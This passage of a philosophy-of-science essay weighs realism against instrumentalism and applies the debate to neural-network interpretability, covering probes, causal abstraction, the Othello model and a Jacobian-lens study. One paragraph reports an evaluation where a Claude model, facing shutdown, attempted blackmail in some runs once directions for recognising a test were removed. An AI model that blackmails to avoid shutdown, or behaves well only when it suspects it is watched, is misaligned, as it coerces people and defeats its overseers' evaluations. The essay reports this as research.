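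A realist will ask why anyone would trust those implications without thinking the theory true. Putnam made a similar point in 1971. He asked what more a person could want before believing a theory, once they have good reasons to accept it for all scientific purposes. They can't reasonably demand proof, because nobody can prove a generalisation about rocks either.

### Does this refute Stein?

Psillos concludes that denialism is unstable. Instrumentalists of this kind admit that physicists can't do without the word "electron" but hold that there are no electrons, which makes it hard to see why the word is so useful. They can agree with realists only by dropping the denial.

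Psillos then argues that realists would give up very little by accepting Stein's settlement. Stein offers them a correct and adequate representation of the phenomena, and Psillos says a realist wants nothing more, provided the representation identifies the causes of the phenomena. But if instrumentalists mean only observable things by "phenomena", then for them theories are again nothing but instruments.

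Much of this restates Stein rather than refuting him. Stein also required instrumentalists to stop denying that unobservable things exist, and he accepted that electrons are as real as chairs. Psillos still differs from Stein in believing that a theory's approximate truth explains its success, while Stein believes that "true" adds nothing to "represents the phenomena correctly". Whether the realist claims more than the instrumentalist depends on what counts as a phenomenon. Stein counted everything that happens in nature, including the behaviour of electrons, so it is hard to find anything that one of them asserts and the other doesn't. If phenomena are only what people can observe, the realist does claim more.

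Psillos also finds Stein vague, because Stein wrote that a theory's usefulness for further research depends on its logical structure but did not say exactly what that structure is. Psillos suggests that it may be whatever the Ramsey sentence preserves, in which case Stein has made little progress beyond Carnap. Stein would then also share a problem with Carnap, who had allowed mathematical objects to take the place of unobservable physical ones. Psillos thinks that an instrumentalist who finds electrons suspicious should be at least as suspicious of numbers and classes.

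### Agnosticism

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is harder to absorb into realism. He reads theories literally, so he avoids the objection that causal laws become arbitrary once their symbols describe nothing. He is agnostic about electrons and doesn't deny that they exist, so he doesn't need to explain why a non-existent thing is indispensable. In the uranium case, he can assign his 0.9 to the theory's empirical adequacy.

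Van Fraassen also answers Putnam's question about what more anyone could want. An empirically adequate theory may still be false, so good reasons to believe that a theory is adequate may not be enough to show that it is true. He regards believing the whole theory as a leap that people can rationally criticise but that the evidence does not require.

Sellars's question still applies to him, since he too relies on theories without saying why they are reliable. He could repeat that scientists discard the theories that fail. But in *Small-r realism*, Norton (2026) objects that a theory may be more likely to survive if it is also right about something that lies behind the observed regularities. Van Fraassen's comparison with natural selection doesn't rule this out.

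It is less clear that agnosticism makes any difference to scientists. Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, considers Jean Perrin's experiments on molecules. At the start of the twentieth century, atomic theory already explained much of chemistry and physics, but the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald still warned readers not to confuse the atomic picture with reality. Perrin agreed that such doubts had been legitimate. He then measured the motion of tiny particles he had made, and Ostwald was convinced when the results matched Albert Einstein's detailed predictions of how randomly moving molecules would jostle them.

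Van Fraassen accepts Perrin's experiments, but he describes the result as an empirical grounding for atomic theory, whereas Perrin thought he had shown that molecules exist. Maddy points out that Perrin could work exactly as before under either description. She thinks this dispute belongs in the philosophy seminar, and she can't see what philosophers hope to learn from it. Van Fraassen would reply that his question is about the aim of science and that he never meant to change how scientists work. If so, agnostics and realists believe different things but have no reason to do different research.

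### Stanford's Middle Path

In *Realism, Instrumentalism, Particularism*, Stanford claims to have found a disagreement between realists and instrumentalists that would matter to working scientists. He thinks many on both sides who take the history of science seriously have ended up on a "Middle Path" and now have more in common with each other than with the older versions of their own views. They share three commitments.

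They expect future upheavals in science to be as deep as past ones. Stanford calls this view "uniformitarianism", after a dispute in nineteenth-century geology. Charles Lyell thought that ordinary floods, volcanoes and earthquakes had shaped the earth and would go on changing it just as profoundly, while Georges Cuvier thought that the great upheavals were over. Earlier realists resemble Cuvier, because they expect today's mature theories to need only minor corrections. Selective realists can side with Lyell, since they claim only that certain parts of our theories will last.

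The realists and instrumentalists on Stanford's Middle Path also think that scientists can compare rival theories fairly, by describing the theories and the evidence for them in terms that favour neither. The evidence at a given time may not settle the matter, but more evidence usually does in the end, rather than the power or standing of the people involved. Thomas Kuhn, by contrast, sometimes made the more radical suggestion that a scientific revolution can leave no neutral way to compare the old theory with the new one.

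The third commitment is that success always has a reason. Stanford credits it to Maddy, who told him that "nothing works by accident or for no reason", and to the philosopher Mark Wilson. Van Fraassen does not share it, since he allows that it may be "merely a brute fact" that observable events fit a theory. Stanford's example is Newton's theory of gravity. If general relativity is true, we can work out in detail how Newton's theory is related to the world and why its predictions are accurate over a wide but limited range. This partly answers Sellars. A rule that works well does need an explanation, but the explanation may be that the theory behind it is systematically related to the truth, even if the theory is false.

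Selective realists and Stanford's instrumentalists still disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which parts of a theory will last. Selective realists think they can. They have to expect later theories to keep the parts they think explain a theory's success, because a part wasn't essential if a later theory succeeds without it. Stanford's instrumentalists agree that the success has a reason but doubt that we can usually know what it is. They see no single kind of part that scientists could have relied on every time, since the equations survived some changes of theory, the entities survived others, and the causal story survived others.

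This difference affects which research to fund. Suppose a funding panel must choose between two equally promising proposals, one of which contradicts a part of current theory that realists expect to last. The contradiction gives a realist, but not an instrumentalist, a reason to doubt that the proposal could be true and so to prefer the other one. A realist may still want to explore a theory she thinks is false. Stanford quotes the biologist Ronald Fisher, for example, who said that to understand why there are always two sexes, one should work out what would happen with three. But an instrumentalist can have the same motive, and also believes that there are better theories, radically unlike today's, still to discover.

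Stanford doesn't estimate how often this would change a decision, and the effect could be small. If a realist gives part of a theory a 90 per cent chance of lasting and an instrumentalist gives it 70 per cent, both would count it against a proposal that it contradicts that part, but the realist would give the contradiction more weight.

Stanford argues that an instrumentalist this open to new theories need not take absurd ones seriously, such as a theory on which fossils are not the remains of living things. His instrumentalist can make exceptions where there is specific evidence. Besides eliminating other explanations for fossils, scientists can study how remains fossilise today and infer that the same thing happened long ago. Stanford compares theories to suspects with chequered pasts. Realists presume successful theories, or at least certain parts of them, innocent until proven guilty,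 and instrumentalists presume the opposite.

### Objections to Stanford

Psillos thinks this view is hardly instrumentalism any more, because it allows scientists to conclude, case by case, that unobservable things are real. He calls it "an extra cautious realism" and says realists can accept it. He also doubts that history can settle the argument about future upheavals, because the record contains both continuity and change, and people will still be able to emphasise either in a hundred years. Scientists may also learn from their mistakes, so future changes could be less drastic.

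Much of the other criticism concerns Stanford's argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He observed that scientists often arrive at a theory by eliminating the alternatives they can think of, and that in the past they repeatedly failed to think of the theory that was later accepted. The instrumentalist he describes is therefore most suspicious of theories that rest on elimination, and has more trust in evidence like that for fossils.

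Frost-Arnold, in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, argues that history does not support this division. Ptolemy considered a rotating earth and rejected it. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed a theory of gases close to the modern one, about a century before scientists widely accepted such a theory. In these cases scientists knew of the better idea and still chose the other. Simple extrapolation has failed too. Physicists had assumed that the electrical resistance of a metal follows the same law at every temperature, until Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that mercury behaves quite differently below a certain temperature. If both kinds of inference can fail, it isn't obvious why one of them should be treated as an exception.

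Frost-Arnold also asks what Stanford's instrumentalist believes. In Stanford's book, the instrumentalist believes whatever a theory implies about things we can access independently of that theory. If other theories and their instruments count as independent access, the instrumentalist will believe in anything that two separate lines of theoretical work agree on, as many realists do. If only observation counts, the position is van Fraassen's. But van Fraassen treats belief in microbes as optional for someone who accepts the theory, while Stanford thinks the evidence supports that belief. Frost-Arnold admits that Stanford could avoid this dilemma by specifying a kind of inference that leads reliably beyond observation, but thinks extrapolation would not suffice.

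Maddy objects that the suspicion changes too little. She thinks that if someone convinced Perrin that his evidence for atoms was no better than before, he would design a better test. The instrumentalist of Stanford's book would go on using and testing atomic theory as before, while adding "but I don't believe it". She wonders whether that amounts to more than the "but I could be wrong" that any sensible scientist would add. Stanford's later argument about funding is meant to answer this, but Maddy thinks it moves away from how good the evidence is, which is what Perrin would care about. She also separates two claims that Stanford often treats as one. Someone can be justified in believing part of a theory now without predicting that every future theory will keep it.

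### Norton's small-r realism

Norton's "small-r realism" rests on a similar separation. It holds that experience can strongly support the truth of scientific claims, including claims about things nobody can observe, but that neither experience nor any other method can make them certain. It leaves open whether any particular science has found the truth. That has to be assessed case by case, because chemists have very strong evidence for their central claims, while nobody has comparable evidence for a theory of quantum gravity.

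He compares this with ordinary life. A 20-year-old in the United States lives another 20,319 days on average. Someone who lives that long and infers each morning that today is not their last day will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Likewise, if scientists have a great many well-supported claims, a few will probably turn out to be false, but that is no reason to give up any particular one.

Norton therefore rejects the pessimistic induction, mainly because it ignores the evidence for present theories. Ptolemy's error is no reason for astronomers to doubt that the planets orbit the sun. Norton also cites a study by Moti Mizrahi, who drew random samples of 40 theories and 40 laws from the history of science and found that scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent of the theories and 12.5 per cent of the laws. But Norton doubts that one can infer much about today's science from such percentages.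 The count also gives minor theories the same weight as fundamental ones, and Stanford worries mostly about the fundamental ones.

Even how we should interpret a well-supported claim can depend on the particular science. When a kilogram of water boils at 100°C and ordinary pressure, its internal energy rises by 2,087 kilojoules and its entropy by 6.0471 kilojoules per kelvin. The evidence for both figures is excellent. Physicists agree that the first describes energy gained by the water, but they still argue about whether entropy is a physical quantity like energy, a measure of probability or information, or just a useful tool. So Norton rejects the general rule that we should read mature theories literally.

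On the question that divides Stanford's Middle Path, Norton sides with the instrumentalists, although he calls himself a realist. He thinks nobody has a general method for identifying which parts of a new theory are indispensable to its success. He and Stanford both accept that specific evidence can settle particular cases, and they differ mainly in what they expect before looking at it.

### Three tests

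These philosophers' arguments can be summarized as three questions to ask when a realist and an instrumentalist seem to disagree about a theory or a description of a network, though none of the philosophers proposes a list of tests.

Whether the two views make the same claims depends on what their holders expect the theory or description to get right. In the film review example, a realist says that the network represents favourable opinion along the direction (1, −1), and an instrumentalist says that readings along (1, −1) are a good guide to the reviewer's opinion. If they only want to classify reviews like those already tested, the two statements serve equally well. If they also want to know what the network will do when someone changes the activation, or how it will handle an unfamiliar kind of review, the instrumentalist has to say whether their claim extends to those cases. An instrumentalist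 who extends it to everything the realist predicts is close to Stein's position, while one who stops earlier claims less than the realist does.

To test fairly whether anyone can pick out in advance the parts responsible for success, the realist must name the part before the new evidence comes in. For example, the realist might say that a later and better instrument will still find the direction (1, −1). Someone could pass this test for one network, using specific evidence about it, without having a method that works for all networks.

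Realism and instrumentalism may recommend different research, depending on the kind of instrumentalist. Someone who thinks that the network uses the direction (1, −1) has a reason to look for the later components that read it. Someone who treats the direction only as a useful classifier may prefer to look for a more accurate one. Stein's instrumentalist would look for the later components too, because he uses posits as clues. Van Fraassen's agnostic also has no reason to choose different experiments from the realist's, so their disagreement can show up under the first test but not under the third.

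## The realist view of features, circuits and representations

Realists about networks hold that features and circuits are part of the network and that researchers discover them. In one way this is easier to defend than realism about electrons. Physicists had to infer electrons from streaks and meter readings, whereas researchers can read every activation of a network exactly, repeat experiments at will and change any value. Both sides accept that these values exist but disagree about whether words such as "feature" and "mechanism" refer to anything real in them.

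Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for a realist view of features. They compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers can't see a feature directly in the numbers inside a network and have to posit it to explain what the network does.

### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four requirements. One is that it must be about the network itself, not the software around it, such as a program that lets a language model search the web. Another is that it must be falsifiable, so that some possible result would count against it. A third is that it must be causal, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, the law that all metals expand when heated doesn't explain in this sense why a rod got longer. A causal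 explanation is that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, so they move further apart on average.

The remaining requirement is that the explanation be "ontic", meaning that the entities it mentions are real. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, the explanation goes step by step, but it is ontic only if the ether exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people who are not realists about science may be able to give only "epistemic" explanations, which help us understand or predict something but don't commit us to the existence of the entities they mention.

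This makes realism part of the field's definition but does not show that realism is true. If features turned out to be useful fictions, no explanation in terms of features would be mechanistic, however well it worked. The definition excludes an instrumentalist like Vaihinger, who regarded atoms as fictions, but not the instrumentalist Stein describes, who thinks electrons are as real as chairs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also need a standard for judging whether an explanation fits a particular network. They call the ideal account of how the network produces its outputs through the structures it has learned the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also matches the network's activations at each layer.

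Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One explanation is that it adds x and y first, then z. Another is that it adds y and z first, then x. Both explanations match the network's behaviour on every input, but they predict different partial sums inside it.

### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction is a formal relation that makes this comparison precise, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues have done much to develop it for neural networks. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables with some part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. In symbols,

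τ(N[i′](x)) = A[i](x),

where x is the input, A[i] is the algorithm after an intervention i, N[i′] is the network after the matching intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, then runs the base again with one internal value copied from the source run. Suppose the researcher thinks one unit in the adding network holds x + y. The base is (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source is (4, 6, 20), which adds up to 30. If the researcher is right, the unit holds 10 in the source run, and copying that value into the base run should change the output from 6 to 10 + 3 = 13. Other hypotheses about what the unit holds lead to different predicted outputs.

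| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 26 = 27 |
| the whole total | 30 |

An output of 13 is good evidence for x + y, because it isn't the correct total for either input and none of the listed alternatives predicts it. One pair of inputs could still be misleading, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree in 95 cases out of 100, the algorithm is approximately right, though the network may be doing something else in the other five.

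The researcher has to choose which part of the network to match with x + y and how to translate its values. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm will fit almost any network, so the test is most informative when the translation is simple.

### When an activation represents something

Interchange interventions can show that part of a network functions as a variable. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions for the further claim that an activation *represents* a property of the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt these conditions, which the film reviews can illustrate.

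The activation has to carry information about the property, so that a probe can read the property off. Information theorists measure this by how much knowing the activation reduces our uncertainty about the property. With two favourable reviews and two hostile ones, we begin with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss, and reading the activation along (1, −1) removes all of it.

The network also has to use the information. If a researcher removes it from the activation, the network should get worse at identifying which films the reviewers recommend. A probe can't show that the network uses the information. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a probe was accurate, but its direction did not reliably steer the model.

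The last condition is that the activation can misrepresent the property. Suppose a researcher changes the activation for a hostile review so that its reading along (1, −1) matches that of a favourable one. If the network then treats the review as favourable, the activation has misrepresented the reviewer's opinion. Philosophers care about this condition because the possibility of error distinguishes a representation from something that only carries information, as smoke does about fire.

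These conditions are much stricter than requiring an accurate probe, but they don't determine exactly what the activation represents. In most reviews, a favourable opinion comes with words such as "wonderful" and "superb", so an activation that tracked only the vocabulary could pass all three tests for opinion as long as nobody tried a sarcastic review. To decide whether the activation represents opinion or vocabulary, a researcher has to find inputs where the two don't match.

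### The board inside an Othello network

A well-known early experiment of this kind used Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all.

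Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. They were small neural networks, and simpler probes that relied on a single direction did badly. A critic could therefore suspect that the neural-network probes were computing the board themselves from traces of the moves. But the same kind of probe did much worse on a network with random weights.

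Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by adjusting the network's activations until the probe read one square differently, for instance as white instead of black, and then running the remaining layers. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't just have been recalling similar games.

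In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler description. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it marks each square by whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc counts as "mine" when black is about to move and as "theirs" one move later. If "mine" is read as +1 and "theirs" as −1, black and white discs both read +1 on half the moves and −1 on the other half. So a simple probe for "mine" works very well even though one for black can't. The researchers could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations along the direction they found.

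This sequence is encouraging for realists. The earlier researchers were wrong about how the network encodes the board, but right that it encodes the board and uses it. That claim survived when the account of the encoding was corrected, much as a selective realist would hope. However, this is one small network trained on a game with exact rules, and the researchers knew in advance that the state of the board was what mattered. Nobody has such a clear idea of what to look for in a language model.

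### Two uses of the no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a general argument for realism about features, which applies the no-miracles argument twice. They first treat the trained network as if it were a scientific theory, since it condenses a lot of data and predicts new cases. Networks do this very well, in tasks from recognising images to playing Go. This success would be a miracle if their representations did not at least roughly correspond to things and regularities in the world, so the representations probably do correspond to something real.

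They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. Its steps are as follows.

1. The explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations at each layer very successfully.
2. When researchers intervene on those activations, they meet Harding's conditions for being representations.
3. It would be a great coincidence if explanations regularly did this without resembling what the network really does.
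4. So the explanation is probably close to the network's ur-explanation.

The argument about the network as a theory is weaker. Training adjusts the weights until they predict well, so it's no surprise that the final weights do well on data like the training data. This is van Fraassen's reply about natural selection, which applies almost literally here. The reply explains less when the network succeeds on cases quite unlike the training data, but even then the network may rely on a shortcut that happens to hold in the new cases too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or depend on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

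The realist's argument about the researcher's explanation doesn't depend on this. A description of a network can be true even if the network is wrong about the world, as in the example of Sydney and Canberra.

The no-miracles argument is in some respects stronger for such a description than it is in physics, because the explanation has to get the intermediate steps right as well as the outputs, and researchers can check those steps directly. Few explanations have passed this test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite one success, Nanda and colleagues' account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock). They acknowledge that other explanations match the layers less well, and that replacing part of the network with these explanations noticeably changes its performance.

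The claim about coincidence also depends on how the researcher found the explanation. Suppose that a false explanation has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test. If someone tries 1,000 false explanations, about 50 of them will pass, so it is not surprising to find one that does. Testing these on new data and with further interventions can eliminate most of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend statistical tests of proposed circuits, but warn that the significance levels people use in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful.

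Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. This seems to claim too much, because no step in their argument rules out two different explanations that match the layers equally well. For any network, the complete record of its calculation on a given input is an explanation that matches every activation perfectly. They reject it as a good explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating, but then a better explanation is better partly because people can understand it.

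Some researchers hold that the best explanation of a model depends on people's existing concepts and on how they intend to use the explanation. Someone who wants a guarantee of safety, for example, needs more precision than someone who only wants to nudge the model's behaviour. Even sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, are built on the assumption that features lie along directions and that only a few are active at once. A realist can answer that a street plan and a road map serve different purposes and can both be accurate. This is a good answer unless the explanations describe incompatible mechanisms.

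### Hacking and the use of electrons

Ian Hacking gave a different reason for believing in unobservable things. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described an experiment in which physicists looked for quarks by measuring tiny electric charges on a metal ball. They changed the ball's charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, which are similar to electrons but have the opposite charge. Hacking concluded that if you can spray them, they are real. He thought physicists could be confident that electrons exist because they use them to produce effects, even if theories about electrons keep changing.

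Hacking was convinced that electrons exist because scientists use them as tools for studying other things. He did not think that experimenting on something was enough to show that it exists.

Steering, ablation and patching often change a network's output in the way researchers expected, but this alone doesn't show that a direction is a feature. These methods manipulate numbers whose existence nobody doubted, and almost any large enough change to an activation will have some effect. The effect also has to be specific. For example, adding the supposed direction for favourable opinion should make the network more likely to recommend a film without making it write nonsense, and a random change of the same size should not do the same.

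Manipulation can also succeed under a wrong description. Some eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and they could reliably make a gas expand by, as they saw it, adding caloric. There is no such fluid, but they were controlling something real, which we now describe as the energy of the gas. Similarly, a researcher who can steer a model with a "favourable opinion" direction is probably controlling something real in the network, but it may turn out to be positive vocabulary or general enthusiasm.

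### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out a large set of such manipulations on Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. To find them, they measured how a small change to an activation in one layer affects the activation in the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

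Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t],

where hₗ,t is the activation at layer l and word position t, h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later position t′, and E means the average. From Jₗ and the weights that turn final activations into words, they calculated one direction for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. They call this method the Jacobian lens. The averaging is meant to pick out a general readiness to say "spider" and leave out whatever an activation happens to do in one particular sentence.

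One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, so that 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, for example, would become 1 of spider and 5 of ant. They left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to 6.

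The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that needed an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 per cent of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The spider direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly, so they also tried swapping the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer.

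The directions so far all came from the lens, so the researchers also built a probe for each intermediate concept without it, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each probe's direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Yet across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens part at its normal value so that later layers could not restore the concept there.

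This result supports realism better than a high success rate alone would. The researchers defined their directions by what the model is disposed to output, then found that those directions also matter for reasoning that does not appear in the output. A selective realist has to identify the important part before the new evidence arrives, and this comes close to doing that. The result is also a reason for caution about probes, since most of what the probe found had little effect on the answer.

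The model could use the same direction to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in different prompts, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the intended answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which appeared only weakly in the lens even before the swaps. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

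Another experiment bears on Harding's requirement of use. The researchers gave the model eight short passages in different languages. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks. The model used this representation for some of the tasks and not for others, so anyone who claims that a model uses a representation has to specify the task.

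Gurnee and colleagues also come close to Hacking's stricter standard, because they used their directions to investigate something else. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model's output identified the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. They concluded that recognising the test was one reason for its good behaviour, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

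The evidence is strongest for the claim that particular directions affect particular answers. The researchers also posit a "J-space", the set of activations that can be built from a small number of lens directions. They usually allow at most 25, and admit that this limit is somewhat arbitrary. There are more lens directions than dimensions, so an activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways. The lens also gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know how much of this is due to the model and how much to the lens. They regard the lens as an imperfect view of an underlying structure, as a realist would.

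An experiment that relies only partly on the lens gives this some support. The researchers fed the model a mixture of two country names, varied the proportions, and measured without the lens how the activation moved from one country to the other. It moved gradually in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the model it tended to jump. The lens's output becomes readable at about the same depth.

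Their most ambitious claim is that these representations form something like a global workspace, which in neuroscience is a system that makes a small amount of information available to many specialised brain processes at once. The outside comments Anthropic invited, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), differ on how far the comparison holds. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark, but note that the model largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say the study does not show separate specialised modules for a workspace to connect, and they think the case for a workspace is inconclusive, though the spider direction could be real even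 if they are right.

### From representations to minds

Goldstein and Levinstein use findings like these to argue that language models have internal representations in the sense that matters to philosophers of mind. They take conditions from several theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. Internal states should carry information about the world and help cause behaviour, and reasoning with them should follow familiar patterns. Their structure should also mirror what they represent, as when a model's representations of colours are related to each other much as the colours are. Finally, a selection process should have produced them, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training counts as one.

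The evidence can fit some versions of the theory better than others. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that a square is black only if the state, given suitable background conditions, makes it certain that the square is black. Others require only that the state make this more probable. The Othello probes, with their error rate of 1.7 per cent, clearly satisfy the weaker definition, but it's less clear that they satisfy Dretske's.

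Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence from models playing games suggestive but not decisive. So even on their view, one can be a realist about a model's representations without holding that it has a mind.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz build an account of understanding on similar findings. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when a feature connects the different ways something can appear, as when the same direction responds to a dog's name and to a description of the dog. It understands the state of the world when it connects features with facts and tracks changes, as the Othello network does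 with its board. It has principled understanding when it replaces many memorised facts with a circuit that produces them, as in modular arithmetic.

This account depends on realism about features and circuits. If the circuit for modular arithmetic were only a convenient summary of the network's answers, it could not show that the network had stopped relying on memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that networks often run several mechanisms for the same task side by side, including crude shortcuts, and they think this makes a model's understanding very different from ours. Because several mechanisms can run at once, a researcher who correctly identifies one may still be wrong about how the model usually reaches its answer.

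## The instrumentalist view: descriptions judged by what they let us do

Instrumentalists about networks judge a description by what researchers can do with it, such as predicting an output, finding a fault or changing a behaviour. They can accept all the experiments that realists cite, because a result such as the effect of swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model is worth knowing whether or not anything in the model really represents spiders. A false description can also be good enough for a purpose, as the caloric theory of heat was for chemists who wanted to make a gas expand. Most people who argue this way about networks are researchers explaining how they choose projects, so calling them instrumentalists is partly an interpretation.

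### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions in its activation space, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, such as "dog" or "Arabic text". A long enough list of directions and their meanings would then describe the whole model. Some researchers hoped to check a model's safety by making such a list and looking for dangerous features.

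Smith accepts that networks represent many things along directions, but he doubts that they represent everything this way, or that larger dictionaries will always bring researchers closer to a full description. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for red, blue and green and three more for circle, triangle and square. A dictionary with six entries describes this well. A larger dictionary might instead have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Training a sparse autoencoder may even favour the nine-entry dictionary, because each picture then needs one entry instead of two. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every example in the data, which would reproduce every activation perfectly but explain nothing.

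Some of a network's variables may also have no meaning in terms of its input or output. For example, many computer programs use a counter to track how often they have repeated a step. The program depends on the counter, but it would be hard to work out the counter's purpose by looking at which inputs make it large.

Smith's most important argument for safety research comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that a system can know something tacitly, without representing it anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching many possible continuations. When it prefers one move to another, it may have no single part that represents the reasons. Similarly, a model might pursue a goal without having a "goal" feature for a safety researcher to find.

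In a later retrospective, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and said in the title that the hypothesis is wrong. He now thinks one objection was probably always fatal to the version in which each feature has a single meaning: if a model understands dogs by activating a "dog" feature, how does the feature understand dogs? He calls the view he attacked "SAE realism" (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder) and thinks it was once very influential but is now much less so. He considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploration and approximation, but not for finding the "ground truth" variables of a model.

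These are good arguments against a complete catalogue of features, but they are weaker against realism. A realist can say that a direction represents dogs partly because of how the rest of the network uses it, so the direction doesn't have to understand anything. Smith himself says function gives representations their meaning. The representation of the Othello board could be real even if much of the knowledge in other networks is tacit. But realists can't assume that everything important in a model has its own feature.

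### Is there one true set of primitives?

Researchers often define features as a network's computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm it runs. They compare finding features to recovering a program's source code from the compiled version. But nobody wrote source code for a trained network, and training rewards correct outputs regardless of which variables the network uses to produce them, so there may be no single algorithm to recover.

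Suppose the network from Smith's example has to name the coloured shape in each picture. One could say that it identifies the colour and the shape separately and then combines them, that it sorts pictures into nine classes, or that it has memorised an answer for every picture. All three descriptions may fit every picture anyone has tested.

An instrumentalist can choose between descriptions according to the task. If researchers can show that the network treats all pictures in a class alike, the nine-class description leaves them only nine cases to check. If the network stores facts that follow no rule, such as celebrities' birthdays, a list of memorised answers may be the best description available.

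A realist can reply that further experiments may distinguish the three descriptions. If the network has never seen a green triangle, only the first description gives a reason to expect that it will name one correctly. Another test would be to change only the network's representation of colour.

The small network that does modular arithmetic shows how hard it can be to settle such details. Researchers first tried every possible input and concluded that one part of the network multiplies pairs of numbers. One of them later suggested that it does this by approximating squares, using the identity

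(x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy.

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A still later analysis found that this part of the network approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. For an instrumentalist, the description "it multiplies" may have been good enough all along. A realist will say that researchers were getting closer to the truth, and the history seems to fit both views. Researchers could find this much detail only because the network is tiny and its task is exactly defined.

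### The pragmatic programme

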